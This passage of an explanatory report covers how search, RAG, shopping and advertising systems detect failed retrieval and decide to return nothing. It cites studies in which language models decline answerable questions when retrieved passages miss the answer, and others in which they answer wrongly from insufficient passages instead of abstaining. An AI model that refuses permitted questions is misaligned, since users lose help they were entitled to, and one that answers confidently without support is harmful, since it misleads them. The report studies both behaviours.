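| Collection score s(C) | 2 | 8 |
| NQC | 1.30 | 0.04 |
| WIG | 3.54 | 1.24 |

Both measures correctly rate the first search higher, although its mean score is lower. But NQC would also be low for a search that found forty equally suitable red scarves, because their scores would be nearly the same. It would be high for a search that found a blog post repeating "gluten-free bakery Eastmere" to complain that the town has none. WIG can be high whenever the results match the query's words much better than an average document does, as pages about Northmere bakeries would.

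These measures were also built to predict the quality of a ranking, which is a different problem from detecting that a collection contains nothing relevant. Average precision and nDCG are both undefined when no relevant document exists. A good correlation with average precision is therefore little evidence that a measure can identify queries that deserve an empty answer.

### Using score patterns to decide when a RAG system should abstain

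Three papers from September 2026 apply these ideas to RAG. They all find that a pattern of scores can reveal a failed search better than the top score does, though they differ on how to use that pattern.

Holdcroft and colleagues tested whether the scores from 11 retrieval models on 28 datasets could predict if the results contained at least one relevant document. Some datasets need only a match of topic, while others contain logical or temporal conditions. On the logical datasets, the top score had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.61. The gap between the first and the 25th score did somewhat better, at about 0.60 to 0.65. The largest gain in the study came from multiplying the top score by the standard deviation, which raised the AUROC from 0.583 to 0.741 for one embedding model on ordinary topic matching. For BM25 on the same kind of task, the top score did about as well as the alternatives.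 Their explanation is that training teaches embedding models to bring texts on the same subject together, so a passage about the wrong year or town can still score very high.

A language model then answered 1,384 questions from the logical datasets, using passages returned by several retrieval models. Without abstention, 63.5% of its answers were right. When it answered only the half of the questions with the largest score gaps, accuracy rose to 68.8%, compared with 64.5% when the questions were chosen by top score. When it answered only 10%, the figures were 74.1% and 65.8%. The score gap is therefore the better signal, but an operator may not think a gain of five percentage points is worth giving up half the answers.

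Veselý and colleagues combined more signals in a detector with 24 features. Fifteen describe the shape of the score list, such as how steeply the scores fall and how much of the drop comes after the first result. The others describe the query's wording and the general level of similarity in the collection. They trained the detector to predict whether the results included a page that fully answers the query by itself. They then compared it with slower methods on 14,514 queries in eight subject areas and on the regulator's documents.

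| Detector | Time per query | AUROC, eight areas | AUROC, regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top similarity score | 0.007 ms | 0.593 | 0.552 |
| 18 signals from earlier research | 2.7 ms | 0.835 | 0.875 |
| 24 features | 2 ms | 0.856 | 0.893 |
| Four score signals plus a cross-encoder | 983 ms | 0.683 | 0.820 |
| Language-model judge | 6.3 s | 0.649 | 0.832 |
| 24 features plus the judge | 6.3 s | 0.863 | 0.911 |

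The 24-feature detector separated answerable queries from queries on missing topics with an AUROC of 0.934, a task at which the top score had failed. A missing topic tends to produce a flat list, in which many pages are about equally unsuitable. However, a language model wrote these queries, and real users may ask for missing things in ways that are harder to distinguish from answerable queries.

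In *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval*, Bacellar (2026) studied questions that need several passages. To say where a film's director was born, for example, a system may need one passage that names the director and another about her life. Bacellar counts a search as successful only if every required passage is in the top five. His detector estimates the probability of success from up to nine features, including the top score, several measures of spread and the length of the question. On MuSiQue, a set of such questions, 39.5% of searches failed. Among the half that the detector rated most likely to succeed, 20.6% failed. Bacellar calls this the "confident-wrong-answer rate", although it counts searches that missed a required passage, and no model writes an answer.

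He also tested whether a threshold chosen to meet a target failure rate would still meet it on new queries. In 2,000 random splits of 1,000 queries, he trained the detector and chose the threshold on one half, then measured the failure rate on the other half. The threshold missed its target in 56% to 67% of the splits, depending on the target. A more cautious rule, which leaves a statistical margin for chance variation, missed in only 4% to 7% of the splits but answered fewer queries. For a target of 30%, mean coverage fell from 80% to 64%. For a target of 20%, no threshold satisfied the cautious rule in 60% of the splits, so the system abstained on every query.

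### Where the three papers disagree

Holdcroft and colleagues conclude that the choice among measures of spread hardly matters, because they usually differ by no more than 0.02 in AUROC. The other two papers give more weight to the choice of features. In Veselý and colleagues' tests, a detector using six signals from earlier work had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.856 for the 24 features. Bacellar finds that query length is the most useful feature on MuSiQue, while the average of the top three scores is the most useful on HoVer, a set of claims to verify. These results are compatible if the measures of spread contain much the same information, while query length and the general level of the scores add new information.

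The usefulness of the top score is also disputed. Bacellar presents his results as agreeing with those of Holdcroft and colleagues, but on HoVer the top score was a good signal. Averaged over all levels of coverage, 83.9% of the searches it selected were successful, compared with 73.0% for the gap between the first two scores and 66.1% for a random choice. Score size is therefore worth keeping as a signal, at least where an operator can test it on labelled queries.

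The evidence also conflicts on how well detection transfers to new material. When Veselý and colleagues trained on seven subject areas and tested on the eighth, AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.706. Bacellar's detector lost almost nothing when he trained it on MuSiQue and tested it on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but this was an easier transfer because both sets contain multi-step questions about Wikipedia and he used the same search method for both. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, query length alone did as well as his full detector. An operator with a new collection should expect a loss closer to the one Veselý and colleagues found, until a test on that collection shows otherwise.

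Bacellar's figures do not consistently support his claim that failures are easier to predict when a language model has helped to choose the passages. The detector's advantage over a random choice was slightly larger with the language model on MuSiQue (0.21 against 0.19), but much smaller on the other set (0.11 against 0.25).

### Relevance filters and calibrated scores

A shop has to decide about each product as well as about the whole list. A calibrated relevance filter converts each similarity into an estimated probability that the product is relevant, and the shop can then apply the threshold rule to that probability. A common method is Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to examples that people have labelled as relevant or irrelevant:

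p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(s − m)))

Here s is the similarity, m is the similarity at which a product has an even chance of being relevant, and a sets how quickly the probability changes around that point. A single curve for all queries keeps the items in their original order, so it cannot correct for a top score that indicates a relevant product for one query and an irrelevant one for another. The filter therefore needs a curve that varies with the query. Suppose a = 40 and a product has a similarity of 0.80. If m is 0.75 for "gluten-free flour", the product gets a probability of 0.88. If m is 0.83 for "left-handed bread knife", a product with the same similarity gets 0.23. With a threshold of 0.5, the shop shows the flour and hides the knife, and it returns an empty list if no other knife passes. Holdcroft and colleagues cite 2024 work by Nicholas Rossi and others on calibrating cosine similarity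 directly. They doubt that calibration can fully solve the problem, because similarity measures how close two subjects are and may not capture every condition in a query.

Such filters need labelled examples, including queries with no suitable product. Clicks alone are an unreliable substitute for these labels. Kumar and colleagues compared clicks with expert ratings at Flipkart, a large Indian online shop, and found that a significant share of queries had bad results even among the fifth with the highest click rates. Shoppers clicked less often on poor results, but when they did click, they clicked sooner. Kumar and colleagues then trained a classifier on a wider range of behaviour, such as swipes, filters and additions to the basket, using 80% of 18,613 expert-rated queries. On the remaining 20%, it predicted the expert ratings with an AUROC of 0.75. The classifier needs data on how shoppers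 reacted to the results, so it can find recurring failures but cannot protect the first person who types a query.

### Cross-encoders and language-model judges

An embedding model processes the query and the passage separately, which lets an engine prepare millions of passages in advance. A cross-encoder reads the query and one passage together and gives the pair a single score, so it can directly compare "Eastmere" in the query with "Northmere" in the passage. It must run once per pair, so engines normally use it only on the few dozen best candidates. Its score may also need calibration, since training often teaches a model only to rank better passages above worse ones.

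The cross-encoder may perform better than its weak result in Veselý and colleagues' table. They applied it only to the top document and did not train it on their material, and they expect that training would improve it. Detectors of any of these types can also work inside the search tool. Chandradevan and colleagues tested four detectors this way, in the tool that can refuse.

A language-model judge assesses all the passages together, so it can combine facts from several of them when estimating whether they contain enough to answer the question. The judge in Veselý and colleagues' study was overconfident. When the search had failed, its average confidence that the pages were sufficient was 0.77. Platt scaling cut its average calibration error from 0.249 to 0.041 but left its AUROC at 0.649, because rescaling the scores did not change their order.

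### The "Sufficient Context" study

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) defined the judge's task exactly in *Sufficient Context*. A question Q with passages C has sufficient context if and only if some answer would be plausible given the information in C. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. Applying the definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a system can use it on live questions. Passages that clearly state a false answer can therefore still be sufficient.

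Ambiguity can also make a context insufficient. If the question is which country Ali lives in and the passage says only that he lives in Paris, the context is insufficient, since there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if the passage adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

To test automatic judges, the researchers labelled 115 sets of questions and passages by hand. They chose difficult cases, in which the passages often mentioned the right person or subject without giving the answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human labels in 93% of cases. Its prompt included one worked example and instructions to break the problem into smaller questions and answer those before giving a verdict. A simpler method, which checked whether the passages contained the known correct answer, agreed in only 81% of cases. A live system could not use that method because it would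 not have the correct answer to check against.

This result looks far better than that of the judge in Veselý and colleagues' study, but the tasks differed. Joren and colleagues used text and a large commercial model. Veselý and colleagues used images of pages and a smaller model that could run on the regulator's own computers, with extended reasoning switched off because it produced unreadable output. The studies also used different measures, accuracy at one threshold and AUROC. Still, the comparison suggests that an operator should test the particular judge it plans to use.

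The study then examined how models responded in the 52 hand-labelled cases (45% of the total) where the passages were insufficient. In numbers of cases, the results were:

| Model | Wrong | Abstained | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21 | 26 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19 | 28 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 18 | 29 | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10 | 38 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 32 | 12 |

The models answered wrongly in 15% to 40% of these cases. The sample is small and all the models date from 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. Passages could also make a model less likely to abstain. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and on 52% with them.

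Joren and colleagues advise against abstaining whenever the judge finds the passages insufficient, because models often answer correctly anyway and the rule would produce many false refusals. On three larger question sets, the best models were right on 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient passages. Sometimes they knew the answer from training, or the passages filled one gap in what they knew. Some questions needed only a yes or no, which a guess gets right half the time.

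They therefore predicted errors by combining the judge's verdict with the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be right. At most levels of coverage, this matched or beat the model's estimate alone, with gains of 2 to 10 percentage points in selective accuracy. For Gemma on the hardest set, the verdict added nothing. Whether a correct answer without support in the passages should count as a success depends on the product. A general assistant may reasonably use what it learned in training, but a tool meant to answer from a company's own files should not present an answer from training as something it found there.

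### Misses caught and good queries blocked

Every detector that catches some failed searches also blocks some good ones. Suppose a system receives 1,000 queries, of which 50 have no answer and 950 have an answer that the search finds. A detector with a 5% false-refusal rate wrongly blocks about 48 of the 950 answerable queries. If it also catches 80% of the 50 unanswerable ones, it correctly blocks 40. The system then gives about 88 empty answers, and more than half of them are mistakes.

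The operator can make the detector more or less strict, with results such as these:

| Setting | Unanswerable queries caught | Good queries blocked | Share of empty answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 25 of 50 (50%) | about 10 of 950 (1%) | 72% |
| Middle | 40 of 50 (80%) | about 48 of 950 (5%) | 46% |
| Strict | about 48 of 50 (95%) | 190 of 950 (20%) | 20% |

Moving from the lenient setting to the middle one catches 15 more unanswerable queries but blocks 38 more answerable ones, so it is worth doing only if a weak result does more than about 2.5 times as much harm as a false refusal. Moving from the middle setting to the strict one catches 7.5 more unanswerable queries but blocks 142.5 more answerable ones, so a weak result would have to be 19 times as harmful as a false refusal.

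The share of empty answers that are correct depends heavily on how often searches fail. If 300 of the 1,000 searches fail, the middle setting catches 240 of them and blocks 35 good queries, so 87% of its empty answers are correct. Research datasets often have failure rates this high. In Veselý and colleagues' eight areas, between 22% and 48% of searches failed. In a shop that stocks almost everything its customers ask for, a much larger share of the same detector's empty answers would be wrong.

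Recent measurements of AI systems fall in the same range as the example. *DeclineCraft* (2026) compares 40 configurations of language models. With a single search per question, they attempted an average of 97.3% of answerable questions and declined 56.4% of unanswerable ones. At those rates, a system given 1,000 queries, 50 of them unanswerable, would decline about 28 of the unanswerable queries and 26 of the answerable ones. Among configurations that attempted at least 95% of answerable questions, the best declined 83.3% of the unanswerable ones. Given the same 1,000 queries, it would decline about 42 of the unanswerable queries and 41 of the answerable ones.

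Weak search results can also cause far more false refusals than this. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a test in which models received five article abstracts with each question. When the right document was not among them, Qwen models often declined to answer on the grounds that the information was unavailable, instead of trying to answer from their training. With the abstracts, one of these models abstained on 74.9% of questions, up from 22.6% without them, and its overall score fell by 0.21.

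Tests therefore need to report both how often a system answers when it should decline and how often it declines when it should answer. In *Beyond Top-K* (2026), two systems declined all five questions that a document could not answer. The one based on plain text search declined none of the 46 other questions, while the other declined eight. Five questions are too few to rank the systems, but a test with only those five would have scored them equally.

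Operators face a similar shortage of data. If 5% of queries have no answer, they must label about 1,000 random queries to find 50 of them. A detector that catches 40 of those 50 has an estimated success rate of 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Checking a sample of the empty answers takes less work, but operators can only use it to estimate how many of those answers were mistaken, not how many failed searches the detector missed.

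## What do online shops do when no product matches?

When no product matches a query, online shops often change the query. They correct the spelling, add synonyms, drop words and widen the search until they get a result. The early changes can find the product the shopper asked for, but the later ones replace it with a different product, and the shop often doesn't tell the shopper.

### One query, step by step

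Suppose a man types "Tarnbrok hiking boots size 13" into the search box of an outdoor shop. Tarnbrook is an invented brand, and he has misspelled it. The shop stocks Tarnbrook walking boots up to size 11 and other makers' boots up to size 14. Shops vary the order of the steps, but a typical sequence looks like this:

| Step | What the shop now searches for | Top result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Tarnbrok hiking boots, size 13 | None |
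| Spelling correction | Tarnbrook hiking boots, size 13 | None |
| Synonyms | Tarnbrook hiking or walking boots, size 13 | None |
| Dropping a word | Tarnbrook hiking or walking boots | Tarnbrook boots, size 11 |
| Widening the category | Tarnbrook footwear, size 13 | Tarnbrook sandals, size 13 |
| Embedding search | Products with similar descriptions | Tarnbrook boot wax |
| Popular items | Best sellers | A water bottle |

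The first three searches are for the product he wants. After the third, the shop has good evidence that it doesn't stock a Tarnbrook boot in size 13, so an empty answer would be honest. Every result from the fourth row down is a substitute, so it needs a label.

Dropping words from a query is called query relaxation. The choice of word matters because a shopper looking for boots can wear another brand but not another size. A query of n words has 2ⁿ − 2 shorter versions, which is 14 for four words and 254 for eight, so a shop needs a way to choose among them. IIT Kharagpur's *Query Augmentation in an Ecommerce Search System*, a set of lecture slides, describes a method that learned from eBay's logs. Researchers looked for cases where a shopper clicked on nothing, deleted one word and then clicked on a result. They trained a separate model for each product category, because the same word can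 matter in one query and not in another. For example, "gap" is a brand in "gap wool blazer" but part of the device's name in "spark gap transmitter".

Some shops now widen the search before a keyword match has failed. If they run embedding search alongside keyword search on every query, its nearest neighbours can fill the page before the system detects that the keywords matched nothing.

### eBay's studies of zero-result queries

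The best-known research on these queries comes from eBay and predates shops' use of modern embedding models. Singh, Parikh and Sundaresan (2011), in *User behavior in zero-recall ecommerce queries*, studied how shoppers reacted to empty results. Their 2012 paper, *Rewriting Null E-Commerce Queries to Recommend Products*, summarised that work and tested a remedy. eBay then received more than 100 million queries a day, and the paper describes the share that came back empty only as "non-trivial".

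Zero-result queries averaged 3.8 words, compared with 2.4 for other queries, and they rarely recurred. Each distinct zero-result query appeared about 1.45 times in the logs on average, compared with almost 20 times for other queries. Any two days had only 7% of their zero-result queries in common. Staff therefore couldn't fix the problem by writing a rule for each failed query.

Shoppers who got an empty result had a purchase rate 0.63 times that of shoppers who did not. The ratio was 0.68 for power users, whom eBay identified by how much they had spent, and 0.61 for novices. According to the IIT Kharagpur slides, whose other figures closely match eBay's, novices were twice as likely to leave after seeing zero results, while power users usually reworded the query and carried on.

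These figures do not show that the empty page caused the lost sales. Someone looking for a rare part is less likely to buy than someone looking for a phone case, whatever the page looks like. One shopper in the logs searched for cheap spare parts for a Volitation toy helicopter, reworded the query twice, got no results each time and left. If eBay had no such parts that day, a fuller page might only have kept the shopper on the site longer.

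Singh and colleagues ran current zero-result queries against old listings to find out how many had failed because items had sold out. With six months of listings, 28% of the queries returned results. For twelve months, the paper reports 22% in one place and 63% in another. The 22% figure is hard to reconcile with the six-month result, since the twelve months include those six.

Their remedy used expired listings to guess what the shopper meant. The system ran the failed query against these listings and noted which categories the matches came from. It then dropped words from the query, trying the longest shortened versions first, and searched only the live listings in those categories. The query "state fair schnibbles pattern" matched 14 expired listings, eight of them quilt patterns. Without a category limit, the shorter query "state fair" returned 3,110 live listings, because State Fair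 is also a film. When the search was limited to quilt patterns, "state fair" returned none and "schnibbles pattern" returned 68.

In a simulation with 120,000 zero-result searches, the system found at least one item for 39% and nothing for the other 61%. Seven people judged its results for 200 random queries and found at least one good item for 77.2% of them. If those queries were typical of the ones for which the system found something, it returned at least one good item for about 30% of all zero-result searches (0.39 × 0.772) and only bad items for another 9%. "At least one good item" is a generous standard, and the judges were not the people who had typed the queries.

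*Query Rewrite for Null and Low Search Results*, a later eBay paper, added a method that replaces words as well as dropping them. For more than half of the queries with few or no results, the method's five best rewrites included the exact wording the shopper tried next.

### What retailers measured in 2025 and 2026

Newer studies improve on eBay's simulation by testing changes on live shoppers. *Retail Product Search* (Sonagara, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared keyword search at the US retailer Target with a hybrid that also runs embedding search on every query. Over four weeks, the hybrid cut zero-result searches by about half. The share of search sessions that ended in a purchase rose by 0.98%, and the value of orders per visitor rose by 1.10%. Target publishes only relative changes, so the zero-result rate could have fallen from 8% to 4% or from 1% to 0.5%. The sales figures cover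 all searches, so the queries that used to return nothing may account for little of the gain.

Adding similar products can also reduce sales. An earlier version of the system used an embedding model that Target had not trained on its own shoppers' behaviour. Compared with keyword search alone, order conversion fell by 6.57% and order value per visitor by 7.14%.

The final version filters embedding search results by the item type, category, brand, gender and size group that the query states or implies, which limits how far the results can drift from the query. Sometimes the filters remove every candidate, and the search still returns nothing. With a filter like this, the outdoor shop would not show size 11 boots to a man who asked for size 13.

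Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, loosens the query and then checks the results against the original wording. *LEAPS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which was built for long, conversational requests with several conditions. One language model writes shorter versions of the query that keep its core. For "quiet portable air conditioner", it may drop "quiet" because sellers do not label that feature consistently. A second model then checks each product against the full request, using reviews, prices and text from product images as well as the title, so it may find evidence that an air conditioner is quiet even if the listing lacks the word.

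In offline tests, adding the check to rewriting raised the share of relevant products in the top 20 from 48% to 79%. The check alone reached 84%, but it found only about half as many of the relevant products as the full system. In a month-long live test in July 2025, clicks per session rose from 0.82 to 1.18. In a separate audit of 200 requests with several conditions, every product on the first page met all the conditions in 84% of cases, up from 41%.

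Gains are smaller when the test covers ordinary shopping traffic and the comparison is with a system that already rewrites queries. In a seven-day test on 10% of a search engine's traffic, *Relevance Matters* (2026) found that a new rewriting model raised the share of users who bought something by 0.181%, and by 0.290% on rare queries.

### Substitutes and the no-results page

A substitute can be as good as the product the shopper named. Singh and colleagues give the example of a buyer who needs a 3.5 mm key for her clock and searches for "size 5 clock key". A seller has one that would fit but has listed it as a "universal clock key". If the shop drops "size 5" from the search, she finds it. But dropping the size from a search for boots gives a useless result. A shop must therefore know which conditions are strict for which products, and it can ask the shopper when it doesn't know.

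Many people don't mind much which brand or colour they get, and they would rather see a close alternative than start again elsewhere. The outdoor shop could write, "We don't have Tarnbrook boots in size 13. These walking boots come in your size." That message is honest, saves the shopper some work and may lead to a sale that an empty page would have lost. Neither the Target nor the Taobao test compared labelled substitutes with unlabelled ones, so neither shows whether a label reduces sales.

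Baymard, a company that researches the usability of online shops, makes a similar recommendation. *Search UX* (Scott, 2019) reports on sessions in which Baymard watched people search for products. Users who reached a page with no useful way forward often left the site. They rarely read generic search tips, such as advice to check the spelling, and those who did often couldn't tell which word was the problem. Users were also reluctant to shorten the query themselves, because the next search might fail too.

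Scott recommends six things for a no-results page: related categories, alternative queries that do return products, personal recommendations, a way to contact staff, advertisements in some circumstances, and popular products as a last resort. If there is only one alternative query, he says the shop should run it automatically and tell the shopper that the original query found nothing. He supports advertisements for other sellers only where the shop's search is good enough that an empty result means the shop doesn't have the product.

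In 2019, Baymard found that 45% of shopping sites offered fewer than half of these elements. Baymard's *699 'No Results Page' Design Examples*, an undated page based on a benchmark of 344 sites, reports that 68% of sites have a no-results page that is a dead end, with nothing beyond generic tips. The two figures use different criteria, so they don't show that sites got worse. Scott's article doesn't give the number of people tested or the share who left, and Baymard charges for its full guidelines. Baymard's findings are better evidence of how people get stuck than of how much money a better page would earn.

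Some designs make the failure easy to miss. On its design blog, the software company LogRocket describes two versions of Walmart's no-results page. When a shopper's filters exclude everything, Walmart shows a prominent message and a button to clear the filters. When a long or unusual query fails, it shows a message, then lists related products in the same way as ordinary results. eBay lets shoppers click a button to be notified when matching items appear. This helps when a product is sold out, but shoppers have a reason to use it only if they realise that the search failed.

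### The zero-result rate as a proxy measure

The zero-result rate is the share of queries that return no results. *Zero Results*, a guide for search engineers, treats it as a key measure of search quality. It is easy to compute and can reveal faults, such as a missing synonym. But it is a proxy measure, which stands in for the shop's actual goal of having shoppers find suitable products.

Suppose 800 of a shop's 10,000 searches (8%) return no results. In 500 of these, the shop does not stock the product. In the other 300 it does, but the search fails to find it. One team removes the relevance threshold, so every query returns the nearest products, however poor the match. The missed products still rank too low for anyone to see. Another team adds synonyms, which bring the missed product to the top in 240 of the 300 searches.

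| | Before | Threshold removed | Synonyms added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-result rate | 8% | 0% | 5.6% |
| Shoppers among the 800 who find the product | 0 | 0 | 240 |
| Pages filled with unsuitable products | 0 | 800 | 0 |

The first team did better on the zero-result rate, although its change helped nobody. The rate can also rise after an improvement. If the shop starts filtering out boots in the wrong size, more searches return nothing, but fewer people order boots that don't fit.

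Vendors nevertheless sell a low zero-result rate as a goal in itself. Lucidworks, which makes search software, tells retailers they need search that "never ever returns a zero results page" and advertises a customer whose zero-result searches fell by 91%. LogRocket reports that some designers deliberately loosen the matching so that the empty page never appears. This can make search look fixed to a manager who watches only the zero-result rate.

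The shop could detect the problem most directly by having people rate the relevance of its results. They would check a random sample of queries, including some that used to return nothing, to see whether each page has a product that meets every stated condition. In the example, none of the 800 pages would pass after the threshold is removed. A search that returns mostly irrelevant products still counts as a success when measured by zero-result rate. For example, *Relevance Filtering for Embedding-based Retrieval* (2024) reports that only 20% of the top ten products for Walmart's query "starbucks pineapple passion fruit juice" were relevant before the company added a relevance filter.

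Raters need separate labels for exact matches and substitutes. Wang and colleagues also tested their system on a public set of Amazon shopping queries that has both labels, but they counted both as correct, which they describe as common practice. A shop that does this cannot tell from its scores how often people get what they asked for.

Query reformulations are easier to collect. If more shoppers reword their queries after a shop starts showing results in place of empty pages, the new results probably aren't helping. *Query Reformulation in E-Commerce Search* (2020) analysed reformulations in eBay's logs, along with the clicks and purchases that followed. A shop has to separate the types of reformulation, because someone who goes from "boots" to "walking boots" may be narrowing a successful search. It also has to count the shoppers who leave without trying again.

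A man who buys the size 11 boots by mistake counts as a successful sale until he returns them. A shop could look for such mistakes by comparing return rates for orders that followed a relaxed query with rates for orders that followed an exact match. Return data arrives weeks late, however, and covers only people who bought something.

Clicks and sales are useful too, but they can disagree. Sonagara and colleagues warn that a change can attract more clicks while fewer people buy. Target's online measure of "relevancy" is a click rate that gives extra weight to high positions, so it is not an independent check on clicks. Taobao measured the share of queries with at least ten relevant products, which rose from 77.0% to 91.4% in its live test. This is a better goal than merely avoiding empty pages, since irrelevant products don't count. However, a search for a rare item still counts as a failure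 if the shop has only three suitable products and shows all of them.

### Sponsored results and the FTC's case against Amazon

Advertising gives a shop a reason to show products that nobody is likely to buy. Suppose an irrelevant advertisement earns the shop an average of 1 cent each time it appears. On a page with good matches, it pushes a suitable product down and costs the shop 3 cents in lost sales, for a net loss of 2 cents. On a page with no match, there are hardly any sales to lose, so the shop keeps almost the full cent. A shop that considers only today's revenue therefore gains most from irrelevant advertisements when it has no matching product, though it may lose sales later if shoppers stop trusting the search.

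The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Amazon accepted a similar trade-off in its search results generally, not only when no product matched. The allegation is part of an antitrust complaint, a less redacted version of which became public in November 2023. According to Fortune (2023), the FTC claims that the founder, Jeff Bezos, told executives at a meeting to "[a]ccept more defects", Amazon's internal term for advertisements that were not relevant to the shopper's search. The FTC alleges that advertising brought in more revenue than Amazon lost by making shopping worse. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Amazon boosted junk ads, deleted messages to thwart antitrust probe, FTC says* reports that the FTC also claims Amazon doubled the number of such advertisements.

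ConsumerAffairs' *FTC lawsuit makes new claims against Amazon* reports that the FTC's complaint also claims Amazon's executives internally acknowledged "harm to consumers", because good unpaid results could hardly compete with "barely relevant sponsored content". If that is accurate, a "Sponsored" label did not solve the problem. The label shows that somebody paid for the position, but shoppers still have to work out whether the product meets their conditions.

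These are one party's allegations, and that party chose the quotations. Amazon disputes other parts of the case. PYMNTS's *Amazon Fails to Secure Early Victory in California Antitrust Case* reports Amazon's response to the claim that a pricing tool called Project Nessie raised prices across the market. Amazon said that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" the tool, which Amazon had stopped using years earlier. Amazon does not address the advertisements in that response.

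The trial was due to start in late March 2027 (Koenig, 2026, *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*). On 9 October 2026 the judge refused to delay it (Koenig, 2026, *Amazon Can't Push Back FTC Antitrust Trial*). A week later Amazon asked the court to drop the claims about Project Nessie and its fulfilment business (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims From FTC Suit*). By 1 December both sides were still arguing over what the trial should cover (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Says Amazon Can't Cut Delivery From Antitrust Trial*). Koenig describes the case as being about an artificial floor under online prices, so a verdict may not settle whether the advertisements harmed shoppers.

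## Can recommenders and advertising systems choose to show nothing?

Advertising systems can choose to show no ads, and on search pages they often do. Recommenders could show nothing too, but their pages usually have a fixed number of slots to fill. Developers also tend to train and test recommenders on picking the best items available, without checking whether any of those items is good.

### Why recommenders fill every slot

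A shop can check a search for "Tarnbrook hiking boots size 13" against its stock. Someone who opens a video app has typed nothing, so the recommender has to predict what she wants from her past activity. If the prediction is wrong, there is no query to check the results against, and she may not notice the error herself.

The page layout adds to the problem. If a designer draws a row with ten places, the recommender must supply ten videos, which is top-k retrieval with k set by the layout. The app could shorten the row or leave it out, and most visitors would never know. It could also change the heading from "Picked for you" to "Popular this week", so that ten weak choices don't mislead the visitor.

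The scores may not help the app decide. Many recommenders learn from pairs, each with an item that a user chose and one that she didn't. A common training loss for such a pair is

−log σ(s₁ − s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the scores of the chosen and unchosen items, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns the difference into a probability. Adding 5 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a high score shows only that an item beats the others. Models that predict the probability of a click avoid this fault. An operator could apply the threshold rule for lists to their predictions, provided that a click is good evidence that the item was worth showing.

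Tests have the same gap. In a typical test, the developer hides an item that each user chose, asks the model for N items and counts how often the hidden item is among them. Like nDCG, this test never rewards a shorter list. If 1,000 people open the app and 60 choose something, the test covers those 60 visits and leaves out the other 940, which include any visits for which the app had nothing worth showing.

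### Prediction coverage

Early recommender research focused on predicting ratings, such as how many stars a user would give a film. The main method, collaborative filtering, predicts a user's rating from the ratings of people with similar tastes. If few such people have rated the film, the system can return no prediction. Prediction coverage is the share of user–item pairs for which the system makes a prediction. Researchers reported it alongside accuracy and treated higher coverage as better, because a system that predicts ratings only for famous films is of little use.

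But a system that withholds weak predictions also scores lower on prediction coverage. Suppose system A predicts a rating only when at least five similar users have rated the film. It covers 70% of user-film pairs, with an average error of 0.7 stars. System B makes the same predictions and fills in the other 30% with the film's average rating, where its average error is 1.2 stars. B has 100% coverage and an overall error of 0.85 stars, which makes it look more complete but less accurate than A, although their predictions are identical on every pair that A covers. Comparing their errors at the same coverage would be fairer. B could also tell its users which figures are only averages, but this would improve neither its coverage nor its measured error.

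The later shift from predicting ratings to picking the best N items made withheld predictions harder to see, because an item without a score stays off the list and another takes its place.

### Deciding not to advertise

In *To swing or not to swing*, Broder, Ciaramita and colleagues (2008) observe that an advertising system, unlike an ordinary search engine, may properly return nothing even when it has loosely matching items. They argue that irrelevant advertisements annoy users and produce no economic benefit.

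The economic part of that argument depends on how advertisers pay. Lecture slides in University of Washington's *Computational Advertising* (2013), which include material from Yahoo! Research, compare two advertisements for the query "mba". One advertiser pays $10 per click, but only 0.01% of viewers click, so 1,000 showings earn the search engine $1. The other pays $0.50 per click and 4% of viewers click, so 1,000 showings earn $20. An irrelevant advertisement that nobody clicks earns nothing, however high the bid. If advertisers pay for each showing instead, the operator earns money even from irrelevant advertisements.

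According to the same slides, roughly half of all queries had no advertisements. This is weak evidence that the system chose to withhold ads, because many of those queries may have had no bids.

Broder and colleagues tested two ways of deciding whether to show advertisements. One sets a single relevance threshold for individual advertisements, although scores may not be comparable across queries. The other uses a classifier to judge the whole set of candidates together. A Yahoo patent application by the same eight people, Gabrilovich, Plachouras and colleagues (2009), *Systems and Methods for Predicting a Degree of Relevance Between Digital Ads*, describes such a classifier. People label whether advertisements are relevant to sample queries, and a model learns to predict those labels from measurable features. For a new query, the system collects candidates, computes the features and serves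 nothing if the predicted relevance does not exceed a threshold.

The features include:

- how many words the query and the advertisements share;
- whether they contain different but related words;
- the bid prices, since higher bids often indicate better advertisements;
- the standard deviation of the advertisements' scores divided by their mean;
- the Clarity score, computed against the provider's whole stock of advertisements;
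- entropy, which measures how widely the candidates are spread over words or topics.

If all the candidates belong to one topic, the entropy over topics is 0 bits. If they are spread evenly over four topics, it is 2 bits, which may mean that the system has matched stray words.

A cohesive set of advertisements can still be irrelevant to the page. Gabrilovich and colleagues give the example of a news story about illegal drugs found in a suitcase at an airport. Advertisements for discount suitcases match a word in the story, and they would score highly on measures of cohesion because they all concern the same subject. To reject them, the system needs a feature that compares them with the subject of the whole page.

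Broder and colleagues tested their methods on more than 28,000 judgements by human editors and report that they could predict when to show advertisements. The editors' labels show whether an advertisement is relevant, but don't measure how much harm an irrelevant one does. According to the University of Washington slides, the short-term and long-term costs of irrelevant advertisements are very difficult to model.

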